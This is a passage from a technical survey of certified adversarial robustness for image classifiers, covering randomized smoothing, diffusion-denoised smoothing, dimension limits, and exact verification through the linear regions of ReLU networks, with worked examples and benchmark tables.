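Signed distance has had a more direct test in anomaly detection, where a program sees examples of one normal class and has to recognise anything else. Béthune, Novello and colleagues (2023), in *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, trained a network to output the distance to the edge of the normal data. For a label y of 1 (normal) or −1 (anomalous), their loss is

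λ·max(0, m − y·f(x)) − y·f(x),

where m is a small margin and λ sets the weight of the hinge term. The last term rewards pushing normal and anomalous scores apart without limit. An ordinary network would simply inflate its scores, but a 1-Lipschitz one can raise them only as fast as the distance grows, and so the best possible solution has slope 1. Béthune and colleagues proved that this solution is the signed distance, up to a shift of m, provided that the anomalous examples fill the space around the normal ones except for a narrow gap. Since no real anomalies are available, the method starts from random inputs and moves them towards the current boundary.

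They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random normal example scores higher than a random anomaly. Guessing gives 50%. With each MNIST digit in turn as the normal class, the average was 95.5% without attacks, and the guaranteed value at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 was 78.4%. On CIFAR-10, the average without attacks was only 57.4%, below the 64.8% of two older methods, and the guaranteed value at 36/255 was 38.4%, worse than guessing. A network trained on photographs of cats barely exceeded 55% at telling them from dogs. On tables of measurements, the method ranked about seventh of 15 on average.

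Béthune and colleagues attribute the poor results on photographs partly to Euclidean distance, which is a bad measure of how different two images are. A network can learn that distance well and still be poor at recognising what a picture shows. They add that a slope of 1 is easy to enforce in fully connected layers, but that enforcing it in convolutions is still a research problem.

Signed distance works better where the task is to measure physical distance. The same method rebuilt the surfaces of three-dimensional objects from 2,048 sample points each. *1-Lipschitz Neural Distance Fields* (2024) describes networks of about 330,000 parameters that represent such shapes. The inputs to these networks have three coordinates, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072.

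## Guarantees from averaging over random noise

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, even one that the user can only query, whereas a Lipschitz network needs a special architecture and training. The method adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the classifier on each copy, and returns the most common answer. This voting procedure is itself a classifier, called the smoothed classifier. The guarantee applies to it, not to the original classifier, which is called the base classifier.

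Earlier groups had proved guarantees of this kind, but Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the largest possible one for Gaussian noise. Let f be the base classifier and η a list of independent Gaussian numbers, one per input, each with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier is

g(x) = the class c for which the probability that f(x + η) = c is largest.

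In geometric terms, g returns the label whose decision region under f contains the largest share of the noise around x. If the most likely class has probability pA and the runner-up has probability pB, then g gives the same answer everywhere within ℓ2 distance

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. With two classes, pB is 1 − pA and the radius simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(pA). For σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

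### Why the vote cannot change quickly

The proof relies on the worst base classifier that fits the observed vote. Suppose f answers A on 99% of the noise around x, with σ = 0.5, and an adversary moves the input by δ. Many classifiers f would give that 99%. An argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result on statistical tests, shows that the one that loses the most votes for A after the move is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(0.99) = 1.16 from x. If the adversary moves the input by 1 towards this boundary, the boundary is 0.16 away, and A still gets Φ(0.16/0.5), or about 63% of the vote. A's share falls to one half only when the input has moved 1.16, and no other f that fits the vote can lose its majority sooner.

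A later proof connects smoothing to Lipschitz networks by showing that, for any base classifier and any class c, the function Φ⁻¹(p_c(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. Here p_c(x) is the probability of class c under noise around x. A move of length r can therefore lower Φ⁻¹(pA) and raise Φ⁻¹(pB) by at most r/σ each, so the two cannot meet until r reaches R. Averaging over noise thus limits how fast the smoothed score can change, even if the base network's own scores change very fast.

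The shares pA and pB are the only information the theorem uses about the shape of the base classifier's regions. Cohen and colleagues proved that nobody can certify a larger ball from those shares alone, because a linear base classifier can have the same shares, and its smoothed version changes its answer just beyond R. R is the exact distance to the boundary when the base classifier is linear, but when it is a neural network, the smoothed classifier's true radius may be larger.

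### What sampling costs and what the probability means

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Run it on n = 100,000 new copies and count how often the candidate appears.
3. From this count, compute a lower limit for pA that is correct with probability at least 1 − α, where α = 0.001.
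4. If the limit exceeds 1/2, report the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise, abstain.

Sampling also caps the guaranteed radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, pA could be slightly below 1. Its lower limit is then α^(1/n) = 0.001^(1/100,000) = 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.81σ. For σ = 0.5, the cap is about 1.9, even for a classifier that always gives the same answer and so has an infinite robust radius. Ten times as many copies would raise the cap only to 4.35σ.

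The 0.1% is the chance, over the random draw of the noise, that the procedure reports a radius within which g is not robust. Otherwise, g gives the same answer at every point in the ball.

Hu and colleagues object that even a 0.1% error rate is too high for security-critical uses, and that lowering it takes many more noisy copies. But lowering α to one in a million with the same 100,000 copies only reduces the cap from 3.81σ to 3.64σ, and doubling the number of copies restores it. The time that certification already takes is a bigger obstacle. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify one image on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet.

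Answering without a certificate is much faster, taking 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image with 100 copies. But a deployed system then only estimates g, and it abstains when the vote is too close to determine the winner. It abstained on 12% of ordinary ImageNet images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius cannot change g's answer, but can make the system abstain by bringing the vote close to a tie.

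### Removing the noise before classifying

A larger σ gives a larger radius for the same vote, but it also makes images harder to recognise, which lowers pA. Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images to limit this drop. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, instead combined two existing networks, a diffusion model (an image generator that learns by removing Gaussian noise from pictures) and an ordinary classifier.

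A diffusion model takes a noisy image of the form √a·x + √(1 − a)·noise, where a depends on the time step. Smoothing produces x + σ·noise, which matches this form when multiplied by √a if σ² = (1 − a)/a. For σ = 0.5, the matching time step has a = 0.8. The model then estimates the clean image in a single pass, and the classifier labels the result. Image generation usually takes hundreds of passes, but here one pass was faster and more accurate. Carlini and colleagues suggest that every further pass adds new noise and so destroys information about the original.

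The existing proof of the certificate still applies, because the denoiser and the classifier together form a base classifier. If the denoiser makes mistakes, the vote becomes less decisive and the radius shrinks, but the guarantee remains valid.

Those mistakes still reduce accuracy. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, show that the denoised image equals the original plus σ times the error in the model's estimate of the noise. The classifier therefore receives images that differ from those it trained on, and the difference grows with σ. Their remedy resembles adversarial training. They search for noise that makes the classifier fail after denoising, and train the classifier on the resulting images.

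The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet at four ℓ2 radii.

| Base classifier | Noisy copies per image | Test images | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on noise (2019) | 100,000 | 500 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Diffusion denoiser and existing classifier (2022) | 10,000 | 1,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Diffusion denoiser and retrained classifier (2025) | 10,000 | 100 | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

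The figures in the last row come from only 100 test images, so they have a margin of error of up to ten points. All three rows use the best noise level for each radius, so no single classifier achieves a whole row. Smoothing still has much higher certified accuracy than the best Lipschitz network, which reaches 22.4% at radius 1. But that network needs only one run per image, and its certificates have no sampling error.

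Carlini and colleagues report that denoising and classifying takes 1.5 seconds per ImageNet image, in batches of 32 on an A100 processor. A certificate from 10,000 noisy copies would take about four hours if that time is for each copy, or about eight minutes if it is for a whole batch.

On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues have the highest certified accuracy at small radii, with 79.3% at 0.25 and 65.5% at 0.5, after adapting the classifier to denoised images. Hedayatnia and colleagues do better at larger radii, with 54.6% at 0.75 and 46.6% at 1, compared with 48.7% and 35.5% for Carlini and colleagues. The Carlini system processes 825 noisy copies per second, so the 100,000 copies for one certificate take about two minutes.

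### A noise level for each input

The best noise level σ differs from image to image, but letting it vary freely would invalidate the theorem. In high dimension, Gaussian noise almost always has a length close to σ√d, where d is the number of inputs. For a CIFAR-10 image, with d = 3,072, that length is about 27.7 for σ = 0.5 and 30.5 for σ = 0.55, with a spread of about 0.4 around each value. A base classifier could return A for nearly all noise at σ = 0.5 and B for nearly all noise at σ = 0.55, so the vote at one level would not constrain the vote at the other. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) shows that this effect severely limits certificates as the dimension grows.

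Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, avoid the problem by proving that σ only has to stay constant inside the certified ball. They use a second smoothed classifier to choose σ from a short list and to certify that the choice stays the same nearby. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the failure probabilities add up. They checked their proofs in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image with 10,000 noisy copies took 22.6 seconds, compared with 14.1 for a fixed σ.

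On ImageNet, this method has certified accuracies of 60.6% at radius 0.5, 48.0% at 1 and 17.0% at 2. At radius 1, this is a 17% relative improvement over an earlier method with variable noise. The same kind of denoising classifier with σ fixed at 0.5 reaches 64.4% at radius 0.5 and 52.4% at 1, but drops to zero at 2 because of the sampling cap. Varying the noise level therefore lets one classifier cover a wider range of radii, but its certified accuracy is about four points lower at the two smaller radii.

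### How dimension limits smoothing

The formula for R does not contain d, but it concerns only ℓ2. An ℓ∞ change of size r can have an ℓ2 length of r√d, so a certificate for ℓ2 radius R covers an ℓ∞ radius of R/√d. For the earlier example with R = 1.16:

| Colour image | d | √d | Certified ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 55.4 | 0.021, or 5.3/255 |
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 388 | 0.003, or 0.76/255 |

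The radius for the larger image is less than one step of an 8-bit pixel. To certify the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 for that image, smoothing would need an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. With pA = 0.99, this requires noise with a standard deviation of 5.2, on pixels that range from 0 to 1.

Two groups showed in 2020 that other kinds of noise cannot do much better. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) considers noise that is independent from pixel to pixel and symmetric around zero. The proof uses a base classifier whose output depends only on the sum of all the pixels. The noise in this sum has a standard deviation of σ√d. Raising every pixel by ε raises the sum by εd, which is larger than the noise is likely to be once ε is a few times σ/√d. For pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, no noise of this type can certify an ℓ∞ radius above 7.07σ/√d,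 whereas Gaussian noise certifies 2.33σ/√d. A better noise shape could therefore increase the radius by a factor of about three at most. Noise spread uniformly over a cube does worse, certifying a radius that shrinks as 1/d.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, dropped the assumption of independence. They proved that if noise guarantees a fixed ℓ∞ radius for every base classifier, its variance must grow in proportion to d in at least 99% of the pixels. Dividing the ℓ2 radius by √d is therefore close to the best that smoothing can do in this setting.

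A guarantee that holds "for every base classifier" must cover the worst case, and a real network may be far from it. A certificate can take advantage of this gap if it uses more information than the vote at one noise level. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) describes two such attempts. Double sampling also takes votes under a second noise distribution, while other methods reduce the dimension of the input, assuming that natural images occupy only a small part of the space of all images.

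The theorems also don't determine how much noise can be added to an image before it becomes unrecognisable. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images remain recognisable at higher noise levels. Enlarging a 56 × 56 image to 224 × 224 turns each pixel into a 4 × 4 block, and averaging over a block cuts the noise by a factor of 4. A classifier could therefore tolerate four times the σ. Since √d also grows by a factor of 4, the ℓ∞ radius need not shrink. Real photographs are not just enlargements of smaller images, so they would gain less. The ImageNet experiments above used about the same noise levels as those on CIFAR-10.

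A similar limit for ℓ2 forces the radius to shrink as the dimension d grows only if the total length of the noise has to stay fixed. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a theorem by Wu and colleagues that the ℓ2 radius from any continuous, symmetric noise is at most 5/√d times a typical length of the noise. For Gaussian noise that length is about σ√d, so the bound is about 5σ in every dimension.

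The shape of the decision regions can impose such a restriction. Suppose a base classifier gives one label inside a ball of radius 1 and another everywhere else. When noise is added to the centre, more than half of the noisy points fall outside the ball once σ exceeds roughly 1/√d, which is 0.18 for 30 inputs and 0.018 for 3,072. The smoothed classifier then gives the outer label even at the centre, so the inner region disappears. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) finds that, for bounded regions, the largest certified radius at any noise level falls as the dimension grows.

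### Joining certified balls

In *Double Bubble, Toil and Trouble*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2022) tried to use geometry to enlarge smoothed certificates. If the certified balls around two inputs overlap, all points in the two balls have the same label. The certified region around an input x is then the union of the balls, which may contain a larger ball centred on x.

In the simplest case, a second input at distance s from x has a certified radius r₂, so its ball certifies a radius of r₂ − s at x. With exact probabilities, this cannot exceed the original certified radius R at x, because the certified radius is a 1-Lipschitz function of the input and r₂ is therefore at most R + s. A gain from one extra ball can come only from sampling error, for example when the estimate at x fell further below the true radius than the estimate at the second input did.

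Two extra balls can increase the certified radius. Suppose x has a certified radius of 1, and two inputs at distance 0.5 on opposite sides of it each have a radius of 1.2. The surfaces of their balls meet at a distance of √(1.2² − 0.5²) = 1.09 from x, and everything closer to x lies in one ball or the other. The certified radius at x therefore increases from 1 to 1.09.

On Tiny-ImageNet, the combined method enlarged the certificate for more than 80% of the images, by 5% on average. It also accounted for the limits on pixel values, since an attacker cannot use points outside the valid range. The gain is small for a method that has to certify several points per image. Such a search must also divide its failure probability among all the points it tries, or the largest radius it finds may be an overestimate due to chance.

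More balls would not help much. After the second extra ball, the points on the edge of the union nearest to x form a sphere of dimension d − 2, and any further gain requires covering all of it. Cullen and colleagues note that the number of balls needed to do this grows exponentially with d. In this case, describing the region in more detail quickly requires too much computation.

### Cheaper certificates and guarantees for a population

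Another way to save computation is to weaken the guarantee. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace the certificate with a quick test, such as whether the network's confidence on one noisy copy of the input exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold using a sample of unlabelled inputs, so that the test rarely approves an input whose label an attacker could change.

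An attacker could also perturb an input to get it past the test, so the calibration has to allow for this. The Gaussian shift from Cohen's proof limits how far a perturbation can raise the rate of false approvals, but the approach suits only small radii. With σ = 0.5 and an ℓ2 radius of 0.14, a rate of 2.7% on unperturbed inputs can rise to at most 5%. To keep the 5% limit at radius 1, the unperturbed rate would have to be about 0.013%, and the simplest version of the method would need at least 7,500 calibration inputs to establish that.

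At radius 0.14 on ImageNet, ordinary smoothing with 2,000 runs of the network per image certified 70.1% of the images, whether or not the label was correct. The quick test approved 56.1% and needed 51 runs per image, 50 of them for the majority vote that determines the label. A combined version, which runs the full certificate only when the quick test rejects an image, approved 72.4% with an average of 829 runs.

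The guarantee is that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs will both pass the test and have a changed label. It gives no assurance about any particular input or class, and it assumes the original inputs come from the same source as the calibration sample. The 5% limit holds no matter which of these inputs an attacker perturbs within the radius, but not if the attacker can also choose the original inputs and so submit only vulnerable ones.

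In recent work, Mu and Lim also make claims about a whole population of inputs. They propose a single measure, tower robustness, and assess it with a statistical test before deployment. Like probabilistic robustness, this measure allows rare adversarial examples.

*Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (Jin, Yi and Huang, 2025) bounds the error rate on new data under attack. The classifier takes a majority vote over predictions made with random noise added to both the input and the network's weights. With high probability over the choice of training set, its error rate under any perturbation within a certified radius is at most its training error, counted with a safety margin, plus a penalty. The penalty shrinks as the training set grows. Both the penalty and the radius depend on the largest singular values of the weight matrices. Unlike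 a certificate for a single input, this bound covers correctness on unlabelled inputs, but only on average over the population. Jin and colleagues use it mainly to motivate a training method that keeps the singular values small, which improved certified accuracy in their experiments.

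## How a ReLU network divides its inputs into linear regions

Randomized smoothing uses only the share of the noise that falls in each of the base classifier's decision regions. For a ReLU network, a program can compute the exact shape of these regions, one flat-sided piece at a time. Researchers have used the pieces to calculate exact robust radii and to train networks that are easier to verify.

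### From on/off patterns to polytopes

Each input to a ReLU network activates some units and not others, and the list of active units is the input's activation pattern. While the pattern stays the same, each weighted sum in every layer is a linear function of the input. Each unit then contributes one linear inequality, which requires its weighted sum to be positive if the unit is active and at most 0 if it is not. The inputs that satisfy all these inequalities form a polytope, called a linear region. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, point out that one run of the network at an input x is enough to compute the inequalities for the region around x and the linear function the network computes there.

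For example, take a layer of three units on two inputs:

A = max(0, x₁), B = max(0, x₂), C = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1).

Each unit switches between inactive and active at a line. The three lines are in general position (no two are parallel, and they do not all pass through one point), so they cut the plane into seven regions. Three units have eight possible activation patterns, but "only C active" never occurs, because x₁ + x₂ cannot exceed 1 when neither input is positive. Suppose the classifier's score is f(x) = A + B + C − 2, and it outputs "yes" when the score is positive.

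| Active units | Where | Score |
|---|---|---|
| none | x₁ < 0, x₂ < 0 | −2 |
| A | x₁ > 0, x₂ < 0, x₁ + x₂ < 1 | x₁ − 2 |
| B | x₁ < 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ < 1 | x₂ − 2 |
| A, B | triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) | x₁ + x₂ − 2 |
| A, C | x₂ < 0, x₁ + x₂ > 1 | 2x₁ + x₂ − 3 |
| B, C | x₁ < 0, x₁ + x₂ > 1 | x₁ + 2x₂ − 3 |
| A, B, C | x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ > 1 | 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 3 |

We now add a second layer with one unit, D = max(0, A + B + C − 2), which switches on at the line f(x) = 0. This line is straight inside each region of the first layer and bends where it crosses one of that layer's lines. From the upper left, it follows x₂ = 2 to (−1, 2), x₁ + 2x₂ = 3 to (0, 1.5), x₁ + x₂ = 1.5 to (1.5, 0), and 2x₁ + x₂ = 3 to (2, −1), and then runs straight down along x₁ = 2.

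The bent line cuts five of the seven regions in two, making 12 in all. It could never cut the region where A, B and C are all inactive, because every input there reaches the second layer as (0, 0, 0). Huchette and colleagues describe this as a general bottleneck, in which the fewer units are active in a region, the less the later layers can divide it.

Without unit D, the same bent line is the classifier's decision boundary. Each linear region contains at most one flat piece of the boundary between two given labels, so a decision region is a union of polytopes.

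Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, proved that the linear regions form a polyhedral complex. In a polyhedral complex, two polytopes that touch meet in a complete face of both, such as a whole side or a corner. Square tiles in a grid meet this condition, but bricks in a wall do not, because the long side of a brick touches parts of two others. They proved the result by adding the network's units layer by layer. The boundary of a first-layer unit cuts straight through every region it meets. The boundary of a later unit can bend where it meets an existing boundary but cannot break off there, because the unit's weighted sum is continuous.

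This structure allows a systematic search of the regions, because crossing a wall leads into exactly one neighbouring region and, barring exact coincidences among the weights, changes the phase of exactly one unit. The structure also ensures that the outer surface of a group of regions has no more flat pieces than the regions have sides in total. By contrast, for k polytopes that overlap arbitrarily in n dimensions, the number of pieces can grow as k^(n−1).

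### How many regions there are

A single hidden layer of n units on d inputs creates at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of n. For three units and two inputs, this is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. When there are at least as many inputs as units, the sum is 2ⁿ, so 100 units on the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit can create about 10³⁰ regions.

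Adding layers can increase the number of regions much faster than adding units to a single layer. On inputs between 0 and 1, the function t(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − 1/2) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 in two straight pieces. Applying t to its own output gives four pieces, and each further layer doubles the number. Twenty such layers use 40 units and create 2²⁰ regions, over a million, while a single layer of 40 units can divide a line into at most 41. In 2014, Montúfar and colleagues used a similar folding construction to show that a network with d inputs and L hidden layers of n ≥ d units each can have at least ⌊n/d⌋^(d(L−1)) times as many regions as one such layer, where ⌊n/d⌋ is n/d rounded down.

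Such counts require carefully chosen weights. In 2019, Hanin and Rolnick studied networks with random weights, like those at the start of training. According to Huchette and colleagues, Hanin and Rolnick found that the average number of regions a straight line through the input space crosses grows in proportion to the number of units, whatever the depth. With 40 units, that is on the order of 40 regions instead of a million. Hanin and Rolnick's experiments suggest that ordinary training does not add many more.

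For the whole input space, their bound on the average number of regions is proportional to (TN)^d/d!, where N is the number of units, d is the input dimension, and T depends on the distribution of the weights. For deep networks with few inputs, this is far below the worst case. For images, the bound still allows too many regions to count, because d is large and appears in the exponent. When N is no larger than d, the bound is 2^N.

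### Two exact descriptions

A ReLU network is a spline, a function made of polynomial pieces that join without gaps. Its pieces are linear, so within each region f(x) = Tx + t, where the matrix T and the list t are constant. T is the product of the network's weight matrices after setting the rows of inactive units to zero. In the example, T = (2, 1) and t = −3 where A and C are active. A complete list of regions, each with its T and t, reproduces the network's output exactly at every input. The steepest slope in the list gives the Lipschitz constant L. Here that slope is (2, 2), so L = √8, or about 2.83. Nolte, Schlüter and colleagues arrange such a list as a decision tree that tests which side of each wall an input lies on, in *The Power of Typed Affine Decision Structures* (2023). They consider a full description of even a medium-sized network far from feasible, so they build the tree only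 for a chosen part of the input space.

The tropical description uses the slopes of the linear pieces. Tropical algebra replaces addition with taking the maximum and multiplication with addition, so its polynomials are maximums of linear functions. Every score of a ReLU network is the difference between two such maximums. The Newton polytope of a maximum is the smallest convex shape that contains the slopes of its linear functions, plotted as points. Adding two maximums adds every point of one polytope to every point of the other, and taking the maximum of the two gives the smallest convex shape that contains both polytopes. In the example, f is itself a maximum of linear functions. The six regions that extend to infinity have slopes (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1), (2, 2), (1, 2) and (0, 1), which are the corners of a hexagon. The slope of the triangle, (1, 1), lies at the hexagon's centre.

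This representation is useful for proving what a network of a given depth can compute. For example, Haase and colleagues used it in 2023 to show that networks with integer weights and k hidden layers cannot compute the maximum of 2^k inputs and 0. But the slopes alone do not determine where the walls lie, so finding a robust radius also requires the constants, and including them means using the full list of regions again.

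### Certifying an input by crossing walls

Certifying an input x requires only the regions near it, and sometimes one region is enough. Croce and colleagues compute the distance d_B from x to the nearest wall of its region, and the distance d_D from x to the nearest point where the region's linear function would change the label. If d_D is no larger than d_B, that point lies within the region and d_D is the exact robust radius. Otherwise, only d_B is a valid certificate.

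At x = (0.4, 0.3), in the triangle of the example, the nearest wall is x₁ + x₂ = 1 and d_B = 0.3/√2 = 0.21. The score there is −1.3, and the formula x₁ + x₂ − 2 would reach 0 at a distance of 1.3/√2 = 0.92. The true radius is only 0.57, because C switches on beyond the wall and the score then rises twice as fast. So 0.21 is a safe but loose certificate, while 0.92 would overstate the true radius. The Lipschitz certificate guarantees a radius of 1.3/2.83 = 0.46, which is larger than the 0.21 from the single region.

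GeoCert, the algorithm of Jordan and colleagues, closes the remaining gap by moving on to neighbouring regions:

1. Find the region that contains x. Compute the distance from x to each of its walls and to any piece of the decision boundary inside it, and put them all in a queue ordered by distance.
2. Take the nearest item from the queue. If it is a wall with an unexplored region behind it, add that region's walls and boundary pieces to the queue.
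3. Repeat until the nearest item is a piece of the decision boundary. Its distance is the robust radius.

From (0.4, 0.3), the search crosses the wall at a distance of 0.21 into the region where all three units are active, and finds a piece of the decision boundary there at 0.57. It continues because a closer piece might lie behind another wall. It crosses x₂ = 0 at 0.30, x₁ = 0 at 0.40, and the corner at the origin at 0.50. The boundary piece at 0.57 is now closer than any remaining wall, so the search ends after opening five of the seven regions.

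In effect, a ball grows around x until it touches the boundary. If the user stops the search early, the distance reached so far is a valid certificate. Computing each distance requires solving a small optimisation problem, a linear program for ℓ∞ or a quadratic program for ℓ2. A variant adds the margin at each wall, divided by L, to the wall's distance. The search then starts from the Lipschitz certificate, 0.46 in the example, and postpones directions in which the boundary must be far away.

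Jordan and colleagues tested GeoCert on small networks that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s. The table gives averages over 128 images. The quick bound comes from Fast-Lip, which estimates the Lipschitz constant and takes about a hundredth of a second.

| Units in the hidden layers | Norm | Quick bound | Exact radius | GeoCert | Mixed-integer programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 50, 10 | ℓ∞ | 0.136 | 0.191 | 1.3 s | 0.9 s |
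| 10, 50, 10 | ℓ2 | 1.289 | 1.555 | 4.8 s | 4.0 s |
| 20, 20 | ℓ∞ | 0.132 | 0.187 | 4.0 s | 0.7 s |
| 20, 20 | ℓ2 | 1.319 | 1.607 | 21.9 s | 5.8 s |

GeoCert took longer than mixed-integer programming in every case. It also took longer on the network with 40 units than on the one with 70. On a network with three hidden layers of 20 units, neither method finished within five minutes, but GeoCert gave the larger lower bound on every image, for example 2.25 compared with 2.0. Part of that advantage arose because the mixed-integer solver tried only the radii 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on, so it could not have given a bound of 2.25.

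The exact radii can also be used to check how close attacks come to finding the nearest adversarial example. The closest adversarial examples that GeoCert found were on average 31.6% nearer to the original images than those found by Carlini–Wagner, a standard ℓ2 attack.

GeoCert treats all walls alike, although the walls of later layers lie inside the regions formed by earlier layers. *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness* (Lim, Urtasun and Yumer, 2020) uses this nesting in an algorithm called LayerCert. LayerCert first divides the input space using only the first layer's walls and visits the resulting cells in order of distance. When it reaches a cell, it divides that cell using the second layer's walls, and so on through the later layers. If both algorithms order regions by plain distance, LayerCert provably solves no more optimisation problems than GeoCert, and each of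 its problems has no more constraints than a corresponding problem in GeoCert.

The nesting also lets LayerCert skip every region inside a first-layer cell if interval arithmetic proves that the cell contains no decision boundary within the radius of interest. Before the search begins, LayerCert can also use a linear bound from CROWN to rule out half of the input space.

Lim and colleagues compared the algorithms on 12 networks for the same task, with two to five hidden layers of 10 to 50 units. They used 100 images, one processor core and a limit of 30 minutes per image. A version of LayerCert with these extra bounds was always the fastest method. On the network with three layers of 50 units, however, every method ran out of time on at least one image.

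They left a comparison with branch and bound for later work, but the results of α,β-CROWN on the 300-unit collision-avoidance networks clearly show the gap in scale. A search by distance has to open every region that touches the ball of the true radius, and the number of these regions can grow very quickly with the radius. Branch and bound can rule out a huge set of activation patterns with one bound, without finding out which of them occur.

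### Training for large regions

If region-by-region proofs are slow because the regions are small, one remedy is to train the network to have large regions around the data. Croce and colleagues add a penalty to the ordinary training loss for each training input:

max(0, 1 − d_B/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D/γ_D).

Here γ_B and γ_D are target distances, and d_D is negative if the network misclassifies the input. With both targets at 0.5, the point (0.4, 0.3) would have a penalty of 0.58 from the nearby wall and none from the decision boundary, if the network classifies it correctly. In practice, the penalty covers several of the nearest walls so that each update moves more of them.

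Pushing the walls away also helps other verifiers. A unit changes phase at a wall, so a ball that no wall crosses has no unstable units, and a verifier does not need to split cases. Croce and colleagues ran a mixed-integer solver on 1,000 MNIST images at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, with a limit of two minutes per image. The solver took almost 2,000 minutes on an ordinary convolutional network and certified 1% of the images. On networks trained with the penalty, it took 35 to 79 minutes and left at most 0.7% of the images undecided.

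To find out which part of the penalty mattered, they also trained networks with the second term alone. For an MNIST network with one hidden layer, the average proved ℓ2 radius was 0.35 with that term alone and 0.69 with both. The average distance at which an attack succeeded was 1.69 in both cases. Adding the first term, which moves the walls of the linear regions, roughly doubled the proved radius without measurably changing how hard the network was to attack. This is good evidence that the linear regions affect certifiability separately from robustness.

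For some networks, the penalty made the regions large enough for a single region to give the exact radius. The table shows how often this happened for the ℓ2 norm.

| Data | One hidden layer | Ten hidden layers | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs | 99.97% | 94.86% | 0.00% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 11.22% | 9.90% | 0.09% |
| MNIST | 0.20% | 0.06% | 0.00% |

With ordinary training, the figure never exceeded 1.12%. The traffic-sign network with one hidden layer allowed a larger test of the Carlini–Wagner attack, because the exact radius was available for 12,596 of the 12,630 test images. For 18.5% of the images, the adversarial example found by the attack was at least 10% farther from the original image than the closest one.

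Later methods certify far more images. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, a convolutional network trained with both the penalty and adversarial training had a standard accuracy of 64.6% and a certified accuracy of 45.8%. The best run of MTL-IBP, on a larger network, had a standard accuracy about 14 points higher and a certified accuracy about 19 points higher. Interval training also reduces the number of unstable units, but it does so over the whole ball, whereas this penalty uses only the distances to the nearest walls, as computed from the region around x.

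### Robust boundaries can need exponentially many regions

A boundary made of flat pieces needs many of them to follow a curve closely. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) shows how robustness increases the number of pieces. If one class lies on a circle of radius 1 and the other on a circle of radius 3 with the same centre, a triangle fits between the circles, so three straight segments can separate the classes. For robustness at an ℓ2 radius of 0.9, the boundary must stay between radius 1.9 and radius 2.1, which takes at least eight segments, and robustness at 0.99 takes at least 23.

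In d dimensions the circles become spheres, and the argument compares areas. A flat piece that stays between radius 1.9 and radius 2.1 is largest when it touches the inner sphere at its centre and reaches the outer one at its edge. By Pythagoras, it then fits in a disc of radius √(2.1² − 1.9²) = 0.89. The whole boundary encloses the inner sphere, and no surface that does so has a smaller area than that sphere. Dividing the sphere's area by the largest possible area of one piece gives at least about

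√(2πd) × (1.9/0.89)^(d−1)

pieces. This is about 18 million for d = 20 and 6 × 10³³ for d = 100. (The published formula has the middle radius, 2, where the argument gives 1.9, so it comes out somewhat too high.) Since each linear region contains at most one piece of the boundary, the network needs at least as many regions.

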